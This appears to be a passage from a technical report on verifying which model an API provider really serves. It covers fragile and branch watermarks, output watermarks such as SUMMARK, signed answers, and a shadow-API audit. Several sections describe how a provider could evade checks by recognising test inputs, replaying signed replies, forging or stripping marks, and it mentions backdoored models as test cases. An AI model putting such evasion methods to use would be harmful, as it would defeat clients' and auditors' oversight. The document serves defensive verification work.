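Wang and colleagues tested the images on models with backdoors and on models compressed by pruning, which removes the least important weights. Pruning a CIFAR-10 model by 20% changed its accuracy by less than 2 percentage points, so a benchmark would have needed thousands of questions to detect it. One *PublicCheck* image detected the pruning 57% of the time, two detected it 98% of the time, and five detected it every time. Two sensitive samples detected it about 84% of the time, and even ten sometimes missed it.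 Wang and colleagues suggest this is because pruning tends to remove weights that have little effect on the output, and sensitive samples are worst at detecting changes to those weights.

The detection rate jumps from 57% to 98%, whereas two unrelated images would be expected to catch the change only 82% of the time. *PublicCheck* probably benefits from having images on both sides of the boundary, since the survey by Gao and colleagues also lists it among the methods that pair samples.

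These detection rates apply when the altered model answers every request. If the provider uses the altered model for only one request in ten, there is a 59% chance that all five test images go to the genuine model, so the client catches the provider at most 41% of the time, however sensitive the images are. The client would need at least 44 images to catch the provider 99% of the time. Using that many is practical for a classifier, since the images are quick to make.

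### Harmless changes

A test input that is sensitive to any change can also cause false alarms over harmless ones. Wang and colleagues claim a false-alarm rate of zero for *PublicCheck*, but the detection rates they report are for deliberately altered models. A copy with the same weights, software and processors would give the same labels. A fairer test of false alarms would run the genuine weights on the range of equipment that honest hosts use.

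Rounding is likely to change some fragile answers, since fragile inputs are near-ties by design. Converting a weight of about 0.05 from 32 bits to BF16 can shift it by up to 0.00012. Noise of about that size changed 70% of the fragile answers for CIFAR-10. If the supplier permits the conversion, a fragile watermark made on the 32-bit model could therefore flag honest hosts.

*PublicCheck* treats a single changed answer as proof of alteration, which makes this worse. Suppose that permitted differences change each answer 2% of the time. A five-image audit would then flag an honest provider almost 10% of the time. If the client requires two changed answers, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.4%, and an alteration that changes 70% of answers would still be caught 97% of the time.

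The supplier can also try the images on several permitted configurations and discard any image whose label varies. The remaining images will be further from the decision boundary, so the test will miss some of the subtler alterations.

Another option is a semi-fragile watermark, which ignores some kinds of change. The survey describes one by Yuan and colleagues that reacts to backdoors but tolerates light pruning and quantization. Their method balances closeness to the boundary against resemblance to the model's response to a natural image. According to the survey, the right balance is hard to find because it depends on which changes the user considers harmful. This watermark would suit a client whose supplier permits compression, but a client paying for the uncompressed model needs one that reacts to compression.

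It is also unclear how well fragile watermarks would work for language models. Gao and colleagues say that research still needs to extend to text, audio and video. A prompt is harder to place precisely at a boundary than an image, because pixels can change by tiny amounts but a prompt can only change by whole tokens. A rough equivalent would be a prompt that leaves two candidates for the next token almost tied. However, ordinary changes in server load can tip such ties, so honest hosts could often fail the test.

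### A check beside the model

The branch watermark of Zhao and colleagues uses a small program that the supplier adds to its API, alongside the model, to inspect every incoming request. The mark is not trained into the model's weights.

The program looks for a message authentication code, a tag calculated from a message and a secret key. Without the key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid tag for a new message. To make a trigger, the supplier or a trusted third party calculates the tag for an ordinary prompt, converts the tag into text and adds it to the end of the prompt. When a request arrives, the program separates the prompt from the tag and checks whether the tag is valid. If it is, the API returns a reply that identifies the owner; otherwise, the model answers as usual.

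In the simplest version, this reply is a fixed sentence naming the model and its owner. A provider could easily recognise and copy it, so Zhao and colleagues also describe a version where the model writes a normal-looking answer while the program favours certain tokens. Someone with the key can read the owner's details from the pattern of tokens.

The mark has almost no effect on ordinary answers, because a customer would have to guess a valid tag to trigger it. Zhao and colleagues prove that anyone who could do this without the key could break the authentication code. The check is also fast. In their timings, a basic hash calculation took about 0.01 milliseconds, a standard 512-bit code took 1.2 times as long, and one type of digital signature took 65 times as long.

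However, the triggers are long. The version that hides the tag in fluent text stores one bit in each token, so a 512-bit tag adds about 512 tokens to the prompt. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their design suits only models that accept long inputs. They show example triggers generated with OPT-1.3B, a small language model, but do not report how often the design would catch a cheating provider.

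A correct reply is weaker evidence about the model than a trained-in mark, because the program checks the request and the key, not the weights. If the supplier replaced the model behind the API, the program would still accept the same triggers. In the simple version, the reply doesn't depend on what the model wrote. In the hidden version, a model writes the reply, but the program could favour the same tokens in any other model's output.

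The reply therefore proves that the request reached a system with the supplier's key, unless the provider has reused an old reply. A client who trusts the supplier can infer that the named model answered, as long as the supplier uses a separate key for each model or includes the model's exact version in the reply. Without that trust, the client can't tell from the mark which model answered.

Zhao and colleagues point out that a provider could save a genuine reply and reuse it when a similar trigger arrives later. They suggest adding the time to the reply or making its hidden pattern depend on the tag in the request, so that an old reply would fail the check.

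The branch watermark is suited to testing resellers who claim to forward requests to the supplier's API. It cannot help a client who buys from a host running published weights, because the mark is in the API and the host never uses it. For testing resellers, it has an advantage over *DeepTracer* because its mark does not carry over to a model trained on the API's answers. A client wants such a copy to fail the test, and it will unless the provider forwards the triggers to the real API. Zhao and colleagues regard the lack of carry-over as a weakness, since an owner could not use the mark to identify the copy.

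## Marks and certificates carried by each answer

A provider that recognises trigger inputs can use the genuine model only for those. This fails if every answer carries its own evidence, because there are no special test requests for the provider to recognise. The client can check the answers to its ordinary requests, or save them and check weeks later.

Judging each answer separately also helps when the provider substitutes only some of its answers, which weakens tests that compare two samples of answers. The chance of catching any given substituted answer is the same whether the provider substitutes half its answers or one in a hundred.

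The evidence can be an output watermark in the wording or an answer certificate attached to the text.

### A keyed word list

The best-known output watermark, which John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, changes the scores a language model gives to possible next tokens. *PVMark* (Duan, Xiang and Zhang, 2025) describes how it works. Before each token, the software combines a secret key with the preceding token and uses the result to pick a random "green" list from the model's vocabulary. It adds a small bonus to the score of every green token, then draws the next token as usual. Someone with the key can recreate each list and count the green tokens in a finished text.

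If each list contains a share γ of the vocabulary, an unmarked text of n tokens should have about γn green ones. The z-score compares the actual count, G, with that number:

z = (G − γn) / √(nγ(1 − γ))

With γ = 0.25, an unmarked answer of 200 tokens has about 50 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. An answer with 80 green tokens therefore has a z-score of 4.9. An unmarked answer would have 80 or more green tokens only about twice in a million.

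The bonus has little effect when the model is nearly certain of the next token. A bonus of 2 multiplies the odds of a green token by about 7.4, which raises a 25% chance to 71%. But if the model was 99% sure of a token outside the green list, the chance of a green one rises only from 1% to 7%. Code and calculations contain many such tokens, so their marks tend to be weak. Short answers are also hard to test. An answer with 8 green tokens out of 20 has the same share of green tokens as the example above, but its z-score is only about 1.5.

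As with trigger inputs, a client needs a different threshold from someone tracing the origin of a text. The tracer might require a z-score of 4, which is 75 green tokens in this example. If genuine answers average 80 green tokens and vary only by chance, a client using that threshold would wrongly flag about a fifth of them as unmarked. Flagging only answers with fewer than 64 green tokens reduces this to under 1% and still catches over 98% of unmarked answers. Real answers vary more, because some leave the model more freedom than others, so the client needs to know the range for the genuine model.

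Other schemes change how the software draws tokens. In Google's SynthID-Text, the key gives each candidate token a series of random zeros and ones. The software then compares the candidates in pairs over several rounds, using one digit per round, and keeps the candidate with the higher digit from each pair.

### One mark on several models

None of this depends on the model's weights, so a supplier can put the same mark on several models, as Cai and colleagues noted. A reseller can then claim to sell the supplier's large model, forward every request to the supplier's small one, and return correctly marked answers.

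The supplier could give each model its own key, or use a mark that encodes a message. Duan and colleagues describe a scheme that encodes a message, Segment-Watermark, which with their settings hides 24 bits in a text, enough for a version number. Either approach works for resellers, because the supplier adds the mark and the reseller never holds the key. Neither works for a company hosting a published model, because the host would need the key to mark its answers and could then mark the output of any other model too.

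Phan, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance*, warn that accepting many keys makes a watermark test more likely to match ordinary text. If a test accepts any of 100 keys, and an unmarked text has a 0.1% chance of matching each, the text passes almost 10% of the time. The client should therefore test only the key of the model it ordered. A supplier that changes its keys regularly should also record when each was in use, so that a client checking old answers does not have to try them all.

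### A secret word set for each model

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, tie the mark to a particular model. Their system, SUMMARK, marks the reasoning summary, a short account of the model's reasoning that some services show beside the answer. A summary leaves more freedom in wording than a calculation or a program, and marking it leaves the answer alone. The provider has to cooperate, and a trusted auditor prepares the system in four steps:

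1. The auditor enrols each model that the provider may claim to serve. It needs access to the genuine models at this stage.
2. It uses a secret key to choose a set of tokens for each model. Each set contains about 30% of the vocabulary and shares at most 30% of its members with any other set, which is about the overlap that chance would produce.
3. It trains an adapter for each model, a small add-on that makes the model use more tokens from its own set. The original weights stay the same, and the provider switches the adapter on only for summaries.
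4. It measures how often genuine summaries use the tokens in the set, and chooses a threshold that flags 1% of them.

Training the adapter minimises a loss with three parts:

loss = L(summary) + 0.5 × L(mark) + 0.5 × L(separation)

The adapter's training objective has three parts. The first keeps the text close to good example summaries, the second rewards tokens from the model's own set, and the third penalises the adapter if another model's set does nearly as well.

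To check a summary, the auditor counts the tokens that belong to the claimed model's set. It subtracts the average count for genuine summaries of the same length and divides by the standard deviation of those counts. A typical genuine summary therefore scores about zero, and the auditor flags summaries that score too low. The auditor needs only the summary, the name of the claimed model and the key.

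### How well SUMMARK detects substitution

Zhang and colleagues tested four small open models: three sizes of Qwen2.5, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. They tried seven substitutions among them, with half the summaries in each test coming from the wrong model. The table shows the share of substituted summaries that the test flagged at a 1% false-alarm rate. For comparison, it includes T5, a language model that they trained to recognise unmarked summaries by their wording:

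| Method | Mathematics | General tasks | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUMMARK, average | 99.94% | 97.5% | 100% |
| SUMMARK, worst pair | 99.6% | 87.4% | 100% |
| T5, average | 86.8% | 52.1% | 74.9% |

On mathematics, SUMMARK caught every substituted summary even when only 5% of the summaries came from the wrong model.

They also tried three generic watermarks on the mathematics summaries. The best result for any pair was 47.3%, and SynthID never exceeded 10%. This was to be expected, since each generic scheme put the same mark on all four models.

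In a fairer comparison, each model had its own key and adapters trained to imitate text carrying the matching mark. The average detection rate was still only 33% for one scheme and 2% for another. But those adapters had to learn the pattern from examples, whereas a supplier's software can apply it directly. Zhang and colleagues accept that the result does not rule out separate keys in general.

The secret word sets may not explain all of SUMMARK's success. On code, the researchers also trained adapters only to write good summaries, without the two watermark terms in the loss, and the test still detected 93% to 100% of substitutions. Separately trained models evidently differ in their ordinary use of words, and counting almost any large set of words may reveal some of that difference.

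In a separate experiment on mathematics, with 1,000 training examples per model, average detection fell from 99.9% with four enrolled models to 74.6% with eight. With twelve, it was 81.9%, compared with 75.2% for T5. Detection stayed above 99% when Zhang and colleagues left the substitute out of the adapter's training, so the auditor does not have to anticipate every substitute.

None of the tests involved an older release of the same size, which was the hardest substitution for *API-TAIL*. An adapter fits only a model whose layers have the right dimensions, so a provider cannot load it into a smaller model. The adapter could fit a predecessor with the same layout, or a fine-tuned copy.

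The auditor can decide whether the mark should react to compression. With ordinary training, SUMMARK flagged at most 2% of summaries from compressed 8-bit and 4-bit copies. Zhang and colleagues added a term to the loss that weakened the mark in compressed copies. On mathematics, the test then flagged at least 98% of summaries from compressed copies of three of the models, but only 11% from the 8-bit copy of the smallest. A supplier that permits compression could leave this term out.

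### When the summary passes and the answer is wrong

SUMMARK certifies the reasoning summary but not the answer. If the provider produces the two separately, it can have a cheap model write the answer and the genuine model write only the summary. The provider still pays to run the genuine model, but the summary may be much shorter than the hidden reasoning and the answer together. Zhang and colleagues say that the provider would need to link the summary to the answer, or supply evidence from the machines running the model, before the mark could certify the answer.

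The mark also depends on the wording. Shuffling sentences or deleting some words hardly affected the test, which still caught at least 99.5% of substitutions for every pair. But translating the text into another language and back reduced average detection to 79%, and to 57% for the worst pair. An honest provider that translates summaries for its customers could therefore lose the mark and be falsely accused.

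Forgery is a more serious problem. Zhang and colleagues imitated the marks using only text that a customer could see, without the secret key or the adapters. The test accepted fewer than 5% of the forgeries from their most successful method for four of the seven pairs, but 63% for the worst pair, so they make no guarantee against forgery. A provider sees every marked summary it delivers, which gives it plenty of material to study.

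### Counting flags in ordinary traffic

A client that checks every answer has to expect some false alarms. Suppose it checks 10,000 answers with a test that flags 1% of genuine answers and 99% of substituted ones. An honest provider gets about 100 flags. A provider substituting 1% of its answers gets about 198, of which about 99 are false alarms. That is far more flags than an honest provider would get by chance, so the client has strong evidence of substitution, but each flagged answer has only an even chance of being a substitute.

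Phan and colleagues give a similar example about searching for marked text. Among a million documents, 0.1% carry a mark. The detector finds 90% of the marked documents but also flags 0.1% of the unmarked ones, so only 47.4% of the documents it flags are marked.

The client's calculation depends on knowing the false-alarm rate accurately. When Zhang and colleagues set thresholds on mathematics and used them on general tasks, the rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.2% to 2.5%. At 2%, an honest provider would get 200 flags, about as many as the cheating one, and more traffic would not help the client tell them apart. The client would have to recalibrate the test on genuine answers to the kinds of request it sends.

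### Who can check the mark

Anyone who holds the key to a watermark can check for the mark, but may also be able to forge or remove it. The supplier or auditor therefore usually keeps the key and runs the test. A client who trusts the supplier can accept its verdict, but the accused provider may not accept it, especially if the supplier competes with it for customers.

*PVMark* lets the supplier prove its result without revealing the key. The supplier first publishes a commitment to its key, like the sealed envelopes for trigger inputs, so it cannot later pick a key that makes the provider look guilty. When it tests a text, it produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows others that it counted the green tokens correctly with the committed key while keeping that key hidden. Anyone can then calculate the z-score from the count.

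Duan and colleagues had to change the watermark because proving that the software sorted a whole vocabulary correctly would take too long. In their version, the software calculates a pseudorandom number from the key, the preceding token and the current token. The current token is green if this number falls below a fixed limit.

Checking a proof takes under two seconds. Making one for 200 tokens of text with a word-list mark takes about 16 seconds. For 2,000 tokens, it takes about 30 seconds with that mark and about 175 seconds with SynthID-Text. These times are short enough for a dispute over a few answers, but making separate proofs for 1,000 short answers would take more than four hours on the server that Duan and colleagues used. The proof also does not show which model used the key, so when several models share a mark, it cannot identify which one produced the answer.

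*Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) proposes TTP-Detect, a test that a third party can run without the watermark key. The supplier must provide an API with a switch that turns the watermark on and off. The third party first trains a small language model on pairs of watermarked and unwatermarked texts. To test an answer, it takes the first 50 tokens and has the supplier's API continue them 16 times with the watermark and 16 times without. It then uses several statistical measures to decide which group the answer resembles more.

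On news-style text from Llama-3.1-8B, the test recognised 98% of answers with the word-list mark and rejected 98% of unmarked ones. Marks designed to leave the model's average choice of words unchanged were harder to recognise. The two rates were 86.5% and 93% for SynthID and, in the worst case, 77.5% and 76% for another such scheme on a different model. A client could not fairly accuse a provider over one answer at those rates.

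Even when the third party tests without the key, it relies on the supplier for reference texts. The test also detects only whether a mark is present, so the client cannot use it to tell which of several models with the same mark wrote the answer.

Wang and colleagues also mention a method by Fairoze and colleagues that embeds a digital signature in the wording, so anyone with the public key can check it. A signature is much easier to use if the supplier sends it alongside the text.

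### Explanations and signatures

In the last of the four methods in the 2019 paper by Canim and colleagues, each answer carries extra data, which they call "metaresults". This can be an explanation or a "quality assurance" key. They assume that a provider without access to the trained model would find metaresults hard to forge.

That assumption is doubtful for explanations. An image classifier might return the label "cheetah" with a map of the pixels that most influenced it. A cheaper classifier can also produce a map, and the client cannot tell that it is wrong without the supplier's map for the same image. A client who can get that map already has a reference channel and could compare the answers directly, although the map would still help because it contains more detail than a label. A language model's explanation is only more text, and another model can write a plausible one. SUMMARK's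 marked summary is in effect an explanation that can be checked.

Digital signatures fit the assumption much better. The supplier calculates a signature from the data and a private key, and anyone can verify it with the matching public key. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly sign different data. The client needs no statistical threshold, and Zhao and colleagues found that signing takes little time.

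A missing or invalid signature does not prove that another model answered, since the provider may have lost the signature or edited the text. But an honest reseller can always pass on what it received, and if it reformats an answer, it can send the signed original too.

### What a signature has to cover

Canim and colleagues do not specify what data the certificate should be tied to. To rule out substitution, a signature should cover at least the request as the supplier received it, the full answer, the exact model version, and a fresh random number that the client chose for that request.

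If the signature doesn't cover the request, the provider can reuse an old signed answer for a new request. This is especially easy with a classifier. Once the provider has a signed answer for each of ten labels, it can run a classifier that uses less compute and attach the matching signature to every result. Language models also give many short answers, such as "yes" or "approved", that a provider could reuse this way.

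The words "as the supplier received it" matter because the provider may have changed the request, for example by adding hidden instructions, dropping earlier messages from a long conversation to save money, or asking for less reasoning than the client ordered. The signature should therefore cover the whole conversation and all the settings, so that the client can compare them with what it sent.

Some providers add instructions that they don't want to reveal. The supplier could sign separate hashes of the provider's instructions and the client's message. (A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and even a small change to the text changes the code.) The client could then confirm that its message arrived intact and see that the provider had added instructions, without seeing what they were.

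A signature that doesn't cover the answer proves only that the supplier handled the request. The provider could request a single token from the genuine model, collect the signature, and use a cheap model to generate the rest. The provider could also alter a genuine answer, for example to recommend its own products.

If the signed data omits the model version, the provider can forward the request to the supplier's cheapest model and still return a valid signature. If the signed model name covers several releases, the provider can still substitute one for another, but only among those releases.

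The fresh number prevents the supplier from replaying an old answer to the same question. A replayed answer did come from the genuine model, but the client has paid for a new one. Replays would also spoil any test in which the client repeats a question to see how the answers vary. The client has to choose the number, because otherwise the supplier could reuse an old one. The number should have its own field in the API, since a random string in the prompt might affect the answer. A date from the supplier is a weaker alternative, because the supplier could still reuse any answer recent enough for the client to accept.

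With all four parts, a reseller cannot pass off another model's answer as the supplier's. The signature still relies on the supplier to name the model truthfully. The supplier must also take part in every request, so the signature cannot cover a company that hosts published weights on its own machines. Such a host could sign its answers, but its signature would identify only the host. The host would need other evidence, such as a report from secure hardware, to show which model it ran.

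## Using benchmarks and identity tests together

If a supplier does not sign its answers, the client must rely on weaker evidence, such as benchmarks and watermark tests. Either test can fail while the other passes, so running both narrows down what might be wrong.

### Four possible results

Suppose a client compares a provider's benchmark score with the supplier's, then sends the provider trigger inputs trained into the supplier's model.

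| Benchmark | Watermark | What could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes | The provider serves the genuine model properly, serves an altered copy that kept both its ability and its mark, substitutes too rarely for either test to notice, or recognises both kinds of test. |
| Fails | Passes | The provider runs the genuine model badly, runs a copy weakened by compression or retraining, or recognises the triggers and uses another model for everything else. |
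| Passes | Fails | The provider uses a substitute of about equal ability, runs a genuine but unmarked release, has a setting that disturbs the mark, or recognises the benchmark questions. |
| Fails | Fails | The provider uses a weaker model, or has settings unusual enough to lower the score and disturb the mark. |

If the benchmark fails but the identity test passes, the client should suspect a bad setting first. The client can reproduce the suspected fault on the reference channel, for example by asking the supplier's own service for less reasoning effort. If the supplier's score then falls to the provider's level, the client has a plausible explanation that doesn't involve another model. If the identity test relies on an output watermark that several of the supplier's models share, the provider may also be forwarding requests to a cheaper one of those models.

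If the model passes the benchmark but fails the watermark test, the client should send the same triggers to the supplier's service. The supplier may have changed its triggers in a new release while an honest host still runs the old one. If the supplier's service still gives the prearranged answers under the provider's settings, an equally able substitute becomes a more likely explanation. The client may not have noticed any loss of quality, but the benchmark shows that the models are equally able only on the tasks it includes.

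A failed benchmark and a failed identity test can have the same cause. For example, a high sampling temperature can lower a model's accuracy and also make it garble a prearranged phrase, so the second failure may add little evidence beyond the first.

No published study seems to have tested a provider with both a benchmark and a watermark. Canim and colleagues propose both tools, but for different situations. The SUMMARK paper measures answer quality as well as detection, but only to check that the watermark does no harm. Cai and colleagues suggest that future research combine several weak signals. The best available evidence comes from an audit that paired benchmarks with fingerprints instead of watermarks.

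### The shadow API audit

Zhang and colleagues, who tested the "GPT-5" reseller described at the start of this report, call such services shadow APIs. The sellers use their own credentials to sell indirect access to official models, bypass the official regional restrictions, and do not document where requests go.

To find them, the researchers looked at papers accepted by two conferences in 2024. They found 92 projects with public code that called language-model APIs, and 21 of these used a shadow API. They then searched GitHub for those APIs' web addresses and repeated the search with each new address they found. They identified 17 services, which appeared in 187 papers, 116 of them accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. Individuals who did not disclose a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results.

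They audited three services in depth, labelled A, E and H, between September and December 2025. Each sold the same eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, which made 24 endpoints. The researchers sent identical questions to these endpoints and to the official APIs, and averaged three runs. All eight models took AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond. Three of them also took MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, and a legal reasoning test. The table shows how far each service fell behind the official APIs on average, in percentage points:

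| Service | Mathematics and science | Medicine and law |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9.81 | 16.96 |
| E | 2.64 | 15.71 |
| H | 6.46 | 14.75 |

Gemini-2.5-flash accounted for most of the loss in medicine and law. It scored 83.82% on MedQA through Google's API and about 37% through each of the three shadow APIs. In the first run, Google's API was right and service A was wrong on 619 of the 1,273 questions, while the reverse happened on 22.

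To check identity, the researchers used LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends a fixed set of queries and finds which model in its database gives the most similar answers. Their database held 60 models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) matched a model other than the one advertised. Three more matched the right model, but their answers were over 25% further from the database entry than the official API's were.

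The eleven mismatches do not all look like fraud:

- Four endpoints matched a small open model from another developer. Two sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, one sold as GPT-4o-mini matched Qwen2.5-7B, and one sold as DeepSeek-Chat matched Gemma-2-9B.
- Two sold as DeepSeek-Reasoner matched DeepSeek-Chat, which answers without a reasoning stage. A wrong setting could have caused this.
- One sold as DeepSeek-Chat matched an earlier DeepSeek release.
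- Four matched a model that officially costs more than the one advertised. Service H, for example, sold GPT-5-mini for $2.18 per million output tokens, and its answers matched GPT-5, which costs $10 from OpenAI.

A reseller paying official prices would lose money on that last swap. LLMmap may have confused two related models, or the reseller may have had an unusual source. In either case, the 45.83% figure measures failed fingerprint checks, and the share of endpoints that cheated to save money could be considerably lower.

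### When identity and performance disagree

Zhang and colleagues also recorded whether each endpoint's performance was inconsistent with the official API. Set against the LLMmap matches, their results fill all four cells:

| | Performance flagged | Performance not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Matched another model | 8 | 3 |
| Matched the advertised model | 4 | 9 |

Endpoints that matched another model were more likely to perform badly (8 of 11, compared with 4 of 13), but there were exceptions in both directions.

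Some substitutes are hard to notice on an ordinary benchmark. The researchers ran Qwen2.5-7B, the model that service H's "GPT-4o-mini" resembled, on the same tests as the official GPT-4o-mini. It scored 42.93% on GPQA to the official model's 44.61%, a gap of 1.68 points. On AIME it scored 3.33% to the official model's 14.44%, a gap of 11.11 points. By the sample-size formula for benchmarks, a client would need about 10,800 answers from each side to detect the GPQA gap reliably, but only about 80 to detect the AIME gap. Service H's accuracy on AIME did fall sharply, as expected if Qwen2.5-7B was answering. A client who suspects a particular substitute can test it directly and see whether its strengths and weaknesses match the provider's.

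The audit's most striking match is doubtful for the same reason. The two "GPT-5" endpoints that resembled GLM-4-9B scored only 2.22 and 7.78 points below OpenAI's own service on AIME. GPT-5 solves most AIME problems, while Qwen2.5-7B, which is close to GLM-4-9B in size, solved one in thirty. GLM-4-9B is therefore very unlikely to have answered those questions. The services may have used different models for different requests, or a strong model missing from LLMmap's database. LLMmap always returns the nearest entry, even if none is close. The official APIs' answers were at distances of 11.8 to 20.0 from their own entries, while the two endpoints' answers were 20.9 and 23.5 from the GLM-4-9B entry.

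This does not clear the two services, since service H's "GPT-5" matched GPT-5 on the same queries. But the benchmark makes it hard to believe that they were running a nine-billion-parameter model for everything, an accusation that a client who had seen only the fingerprint might have made.

LLMmap correctly identified Gemini-2.5-flash at all three services, although the model's medical score had fallen by more than half. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the services ran the genuine model with its reasoning reduced or switched off to save money. Reduced reasoning may not fully explain the drop, because DeepSeek-Chat, which has no reasoning stage, got about 73% of the same medical questions right through its official API. The three services also scored within a point of each other, so they may have shared a source or a fault. A client who sees such a drop should read the raw answers to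 check whether they are empty, cut off or in the wrong format.

Even a sensitive text comparison can miss a large loss of quality. On AIME, Gemini-2.5-pro from service A scored 40 points below Google's API. LLMmap still identified it as Gemini-2.5-pro, and Model Equality Testing, which compares samples of answers, found no significant difference on the same questions.

The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much of the drop in accuracy was associated with an identity mismatch, controlling for price, LLMmap distance and whether the model was a reasoning model. A mismatch predicted an extra drop of only 0.22 points (p = 0.98), so it did not reliably predict a loss of accuracy. But with 24 endpoints, the estimate is very imprecise, and its standard error of 7.25 points is compatible with an effect of about 15 points in either direction. When the researchers left out the three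 Gemini-2.5-flash endpoints, the estimate rose to 7.72 points (p = 0.05). They chose that exclusion after seeing the data, so this result is suggestive at best.

Price did not predict the drop in accuracy either, so paying a reseller more was no protection.

### Flagging on either test or on both

A client with two tests of the same claim can flag a provider that fails either test, or only one that fails both. To work out the consequences of each rule, the client needs each test's error rates on services whose models are known.

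Zhang and colleagues built six such services. Three honestly served GPT-5, Gemini-2.0-flash and DeepSeek-Reasoner. The other three claimed to serve those models but used GLM-4-9B, Gemini-2.5-flash and DeepSeek-Chat. LLMmap wrongly flagged the honest services 3% of the time and missed the substitutes 5% of the time. For Model Equality Testing, the rates were 4.67% and 18.67%.

If the two tests make their errors independently, the rates for the combinations follow from multiplication. An honest provider escapes both tests with a probability of 0.97 × 0.9533, or about 92.5%. A dishonest one escapes both with a probability of 0.05 × 0.1867, or about 0.9%. When the client requires both tests to fail, the multiplication applies the other way round:

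| Rule | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| LLMmap alone | 3% | 5% |
| Model Equality Testing alone | 4.67% | 18.67% |
| Flag if either fails | 7.5% | 0.9% |
| Flag only if both fail | 0.14% | 23% |

Flagging on either test suits a client deciding whether to look further, because it misses little. Requiring both suits a client about to make an accusation. In the audit itself, the researchers' summary flags 16 of the 24 endpoints on at least one of the two tests and 13 on both. (They count an unusually large LLMmap distance as a failure.)

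These miss rates apply only when a provider uses one of three substitute models for all of its traffic, and all three were in LLMmap's database. The rates would be higher if the provider used a substitute for only a tenth of its traffic, or used one that was not in the database.

The rules also assume that both tests measure the same thing. If one is a benchmark and the other an identity test, a client who flags a model only when it fails both will miss every substitute that passes the benchmark. Flagging a model that fails either test catches those substitutes, but does not distinguish them from genuine models that are badly configured. The client should therefore record the two results separately and use a combined rule only to decide whether to investigate.

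### When the errors overlap

The 0.14% figure depends heavily on the assumption that the two tests' errors are independent. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* explains that researchers often assume independence because it simplifies the mathematics and manufacturers typically do not report how their tests' errors are related. Zhang and colleagues likewise give error rates for each test but not how often both were wrong.

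Medical and veterinary researchers handle this by adding a covariance term, which measures how much more often two errors coincide than they would by chance. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for an intestinal disease in sheep, gives formulas of this kind. For a provider audit they amount to:

both tests flag an honest provider = f₁ × f₂ + covariance

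either test flags an honest provider = f₁ + f₂ − (f₁ × f₂ + covariance)

Here f₁ and f₂ are the two false-alarm rates. The formulas for misses work the same way, with the miss rates in place of f₁ and f₂. The covariance has limits, because two errors cannot coincide more often than the rarer one occurs. For the two tests in the audit, this gives the following ranges:

| | No overlap | Independent | Greatest possible overlap |
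|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, either fails | 7.7% | 7.5% | 4.7% |
| Misses, either fails | 0% | 0.9% | 5% |
| False alarms, both fail | 0% | 0.14% | 3% |
| Misses, both fail | 23.7% | 22.7% | 18.7% |

If the client accuses a provider only when the model fails both tests, overlap hardly changes the rate of misses, but it could make false alarms over 20 times as common as they would be if the tests were independent. The chance of accusing an honest provider could be one in 33 rather than one in 700.

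LLMmap and Model Equality Testing are likely to share some false alarms, because both examine text, which a hidden system prompt or an unusual temperature can change. Suppose that one honest provider in ten has an odd setting, which makes LLMmap flag it 20% of the time and Model Equality Testing 30%. If the overall false-alarm rates stay at 3% and 4.67%, both tests flag an honest provider about 0.6% of the time, more than four times the rate expected if their false alarms were independent. The tests can also share misses, since a close relative of the genuine model may pass both.

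Two tests can also make errors on the same case less often than they would by chance. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* describes the extreme, in which two tests always disagree about people who have the disease. Flagging anyone who tests positive on either test would then catch everyone with the disease, while requiring positive results on both would catch none of them.

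Clients can measure how much their tests' errors overlap by running both tests many times on the genuine model, under the settings an honest provider might use, and counting how often they fail together. A benchmark and a watermark differ more in what they measure than two text comparisons do, so their errors may overlap less, but some causes, such as a high temperature, still affect both.

### When the provider recognises some of the tests

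All these error rates assume that the provider treats the client's tests like any other request. Suppose instead that it answers a share ρ of ordinary requests with a substitute model, but recognises a share d of the tests, by whatever means, and always answers those with the genuine model.

One test exposes the provider only if the provider fails to recognise it, which has a probability of 1 − d, and then answers it with the substitute, which has a probability of ρ. If every test that reaches the substitute exposes it, n tests catch the provider with a probability of

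1 − (1 − ρ(1 − d))ⁿ

With ρ = 0.1 and n = 50, the client catches the provider 99.5% of the time if the provider recognises none of the tests, and 39.5% of the time if the provider recognises 90% of them. For a 95% chance of catching the provider, the client needs 29 tests in the first case and 299 in the second. If the provider recognises every test, no number of tests is enough.

The formula assumes that the provider recognises each test independently, so it overestimates the client's chance of catching the provider if the tests resemble each other. Suppose the provider has a 90% chance of recognising all 50 tests and a 10% chance of recognising none. The average share recognised is still 90%, but the client catches the provider only about 10% of the time. A varied set of tests therefore protects the client better than a large set of similar ones.

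Real tests also miss some substitutes and flag some genuine answers. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, present an audit called IRIS that allows for both. It asks a service for random numbers or strings, which models produce with characteristic biases, and counts the answers that look unlike the genuine model's. If that happens to a share α of genuine answers and a share q of substituted ones, the expected share in an audit, with recognition added, is

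α + ρ(1 − d)(q − α)

The client flags the provider when the count is too high to be chance. The table compares perfect tests with imperfect ones with α = 2% and q = 60%. The provider substitutes a tenth of its traffic, and the client sets its threshold for the imperfect tests to keep false alarms below 5%.

| Tests sent | Share recognised | Caught with perfect tests | Caught with imperfect tests |
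|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | None | 99.5% | 55% |
| 50 | 90% | 39.5% | 4% |
| 200 | None | over 99.9% | 99% |
| 200 | 90% | 87% | 15% |

A test that can identify a single answer as coming from a substitute model has an advantage when substitution is rare. According to the IRIS paper, the number of queries such a test needs is roughly inversely proportional to the share of answers substituted, as long as the substitute produces identifiable answers often enough. When that share is halved, the test needs about twice as many queries, while a comparison of benchmark averages needs four times as many questions.

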